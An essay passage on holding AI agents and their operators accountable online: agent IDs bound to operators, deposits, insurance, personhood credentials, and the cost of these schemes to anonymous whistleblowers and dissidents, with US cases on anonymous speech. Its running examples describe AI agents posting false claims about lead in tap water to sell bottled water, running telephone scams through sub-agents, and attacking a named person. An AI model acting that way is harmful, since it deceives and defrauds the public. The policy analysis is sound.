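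The links between instances would help when one operator runs many agents. In an example from the paper, someone tells an agent to carry out telephone scams, and it creates sub-agents with several AI companies to make the calls. If the telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and then, with a warrant, ask the company that ran it who the user was. If the forty towns' message boards required such IDs, their moderators could see that all the tap-water accounts came from one source, even if they didn't learn who was behind it.

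To find the person responsible, somebody has to connect the ID to a legal identity. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and reveal it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had carried a bound ID, he would have had somewhere to send a complaint without waiting for the operator to come forward.

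IDs are harder to issue to operators who run downloaded models at home, because no company is there to issue them. The 2024 paper suggests a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. Such a service would let honest hobbyists keep using websites that require IDs. But if it gave an ID to anyone who asked, the ID would be another easily replaced pseudonym.

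Websites can slow down or refuse agents that have no ID. This works for an agent that books flights through a channel built for agents, but the tap-water account claims to be a resident, and nobody asks residents for an agent ID. A personhood credential would cover this case, because the operator of an account with neither an agent ID nor a personhood credential would have to explain why.

Certificates attached to an ID can also mislead. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The 2025 paper cites evidence that websites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dishonest websites had more need of a seal.

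Standards are at an early stage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends lasting IDs that distinguish individual agent instances and link them to whoever they act for, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of their actions. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, has a first draft of a method for bots to sign their requests to websites. The signature identifies an organisation, such as the one running a search crawler, but not the end user behind an agent. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents operate on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to know whether agent IDs would work at scale, and these drafts and launches have not settled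 the question.

### Deposits and insurance

An ID gives an agent a record, but the record deters the agent's operator from misconduct only if the operator loses something when the record is bad. Friedman and Resnick mention the option of a bond, a deposit that the holder of a new name forfeits if an authority finds that they misbehaved. Honest speakers would get their money back, which they would not with an entry fee.

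If the board required a $2,000 deposit for every AI agent, a lie with a 50% chance of discovery would cost the seller $1,000 on average, as much as the lie earned. This would be true even if new names were free and nobody ever learned who the seller was. The board could pay the forfeited money to families who had bought bottled water they did not need.

Somebody would have to decide which posts were lies. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees partly because fees need no such judge, and people online often distrust central authorities. A strict judge could also deter an agent that was right about the lead but could not yet prove it. A volunteer group with a useful water-testing agent might not have $2,000 to lock up. Idena avoids this last problem by holding back part of an account's earnings, so the deposit grows with the account, but this works only for accounts that earn something.

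An insurer could instead promise to pay for the harm an agent causes, and charge more for agents with worse records. Chan and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that data on how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help set the price. Insurance can cover far larger losses than a deposit can, but it may make operators careless, because somebody else pays. It also suits mistakes better than lies, since insurers do not normally cover deliberate fraud.

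If an agent misbehaves, its operator loses the deposit under a deposit scheme and pays higher premiums under an insurance scheme. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, the agent itself still has nothing at stake, but that matters little if the operator can correct it or switch it off.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Does it persist? | Is it costly to replace? | Does it reach a responsible party? | Who can unmask that party? |
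|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Only if the holder keeps it | No | Not reliably | Perhaps the platform or internet provider |
| Once-in-a-lifetime identifier | Yes, within one arena | Yes, unless the holder uses another person's identity | It reaches one person's pseudonym | Nobody, through the certificate |
| Personhood credential | Yes, on each website | Yes, apart from extra issuers and rented credentials | It reaches one person's pseudonym | Nobody, through the credential |
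| Agent ID alone | Usually as long as the instance or its records last | Usually not | It reaches the company that issued it | That company, if it knows its user |
| Agent ID bound to an operator | Yes, if the binding carries over to new agents | As costly as a new legal identity | Yes | The intermediary that holds the name |

A deposit could make any of these names more expensive to abandon. But the credentials that best protect speakers are the least useful to someone seeking compensation. A board could ban the seller's pseudonym for life, but a family that had spent $500 on bottled water could not sue a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing the person behind an AI agent requires identifying them, which a personhood credential alone does not make possible.

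### Who needs anonymity

Measures that make it easier to punish people for false statements also make it easier to punish them for true ones. If managers at the treatment works hid the test results, the engineer who reveals them could lose his job for telling the truth. The people who know most about wrongdoing often depend on the people who committed it, so requiring everyone to speak under their own name would silence some of the best witnesses.

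Some people who accuse nobody also need protection. Friedman and Resnick point out that support forums for people with AIDS could not function without some guarantee of anonymity. A dissident may face prison for a post that would be unremarkable elsewhere. Credentials that hide the holder's name help these people only if they trust the mathematics behind them. Adler and colleagues warn that people who merely fear exposure may stay silent too.

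Many people could not get a credential based on official documents. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Refugees may have lost their papers or be fleeing the government that would have to replace them.

Issuers would also gain power over speech. In Porcelli's scheme, a state that ran the issuer could not see which websites people visited, but it would know who had collected tokens and how often. It could revoke a critic's identity credential, and the critic would then be unable to get new tokens when the current ones expired. Adler and colleagues mention that a hostile government could suppress dissent by limiting who gets credentials. Private issuers have different weaknesses. People cannot change their irises if somebody steals a scan, and a company can change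 its terms or go bankrupt.

*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital participation should be a right of every real person and should not depend on identity documents, which can be lost or stolen. It examines "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at the same time and each receives one anonymous token. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the organisers can limit each person to one token without collecting names or biometric scans. However, dissidents may not want to attend, and some people may be too ill to do so.

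Making credentials optional does not fully answer these objections. In Friedman and Resnick's game, everyone ends up with a certified name, because anyone without one looks untrustworthy. Adler and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to AI agents, and accept that others might dismiss what people without credentials say. A refugee on the message board could post without a credential, but her neighbours might treat her as a bot.

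### Anonymous speech in American law

American courts have given anonymous speakers considerable protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 under a law requiring campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the law was unconstitutional as applied to her, calling anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

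Ohio had argued that names help voters judge a message and also deter fraud. The court replied that the name of an unknown private citizen does little to help a reader evaluate a leaflet, and that Ohio already had laws against false campaign statements. The first reply fits the tap-water post, since the resident would learn almost nothing about lead from an unfamiliar name. It is less convincing about deterrence, because having to give a name can discourage someone from lying even if no reader would recognise it. Justice Antonin Scalia made much the same point in dissent, writing that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability".

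The court limited its ruling by distinguishing a leaflet like McIntyre's from campaign spending, where the state has stronger reasons to require disclosure. It later upheld rules that make groups name themselves in election advertisements. A law that only requires bots to disclose that they are bots seems easier to defend than Ohio's, because it does not require anyone to give their name.

The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued in 2019 that such a law can still threaten anonymous humans. Somebody has to decide whether an unlabelled account belongs to a bot, and an accused person may have to reveal who they are to prove they are human. If the water company reported the engineer's account as an undeclared bot, he would have to identify himself to the board or risk losing the account. The company might sincerely suspect a bot or might just want to find him, and a moderator would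 have trouble telling which.

### Stable pseudonyms and court orders

A personhood credential gives the engineer a third choice, which is to prove that he is human without revealing his name. This is a strong reply to Lamo and Calo if he already has a credential and the authorities accept it. But a credential does not help someone without documents. The law would also catch few careful operators, since the seller could rent a credential and pass the same check.

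Stable pseudonyms answer part of Scalia's objection. A patient who has posted accurately for five years under one invented name has a reputation to lose, and her readers can judge her record without knowing who she is. But a long record also contains clues to her identity. In the Zurich experiment, a model inferred users' age, location and politics from about 100 posts and comments. If someone works out who she is, a rule that stops cheats from replacing their pseudonyms would also stop her from replacing hers. A scheme could let people replace an exposed name and carry over their good and bad ratings, although a careful reader might still link the new name to the old one.

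For serious harms, a court could order an intermediary to unmask a speaker, and American courts already have tests for when to do so. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company seeking a critic's identity must try to notify the critic, specify the statements it objects to, and produce evidence for each part of its claim. The judge must then weigh the critic's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the company's case. Under such a test, a water company suing over the engineer's warning would need evidence that the warning was false, which it would struggle to produce if he were right, while a family suing the bottled-water seller could present clean test results.

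A court can order the disclosure only of records that somebody has. A blind signature is designed to leave none, so this safeguard requires the kind of intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe. The intermediary's list of names would attract hackers and governments. A designer could split the key to the list so that, for example, a judge and an independent body must cooperate to reveal a name. That would protect the engineer reasonably well in a country with independent courts, but it would do little for a dissident whose government controls both keyholders.

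A town could limit the damage by requiring recoverable names only from operators of AI agents and letting humans use credentials that nobody can trace to them. But some operators need anonymity too. A whistleblower might have an AI system rewrite and post a warning so that colleagues do not recognise his writing style. The town would have to decide whether to treat him as an anonymous human or as the operator of an AI agent. If it treated him as an operator, his name would be recoverable, and his employer would have a reason to seek it.
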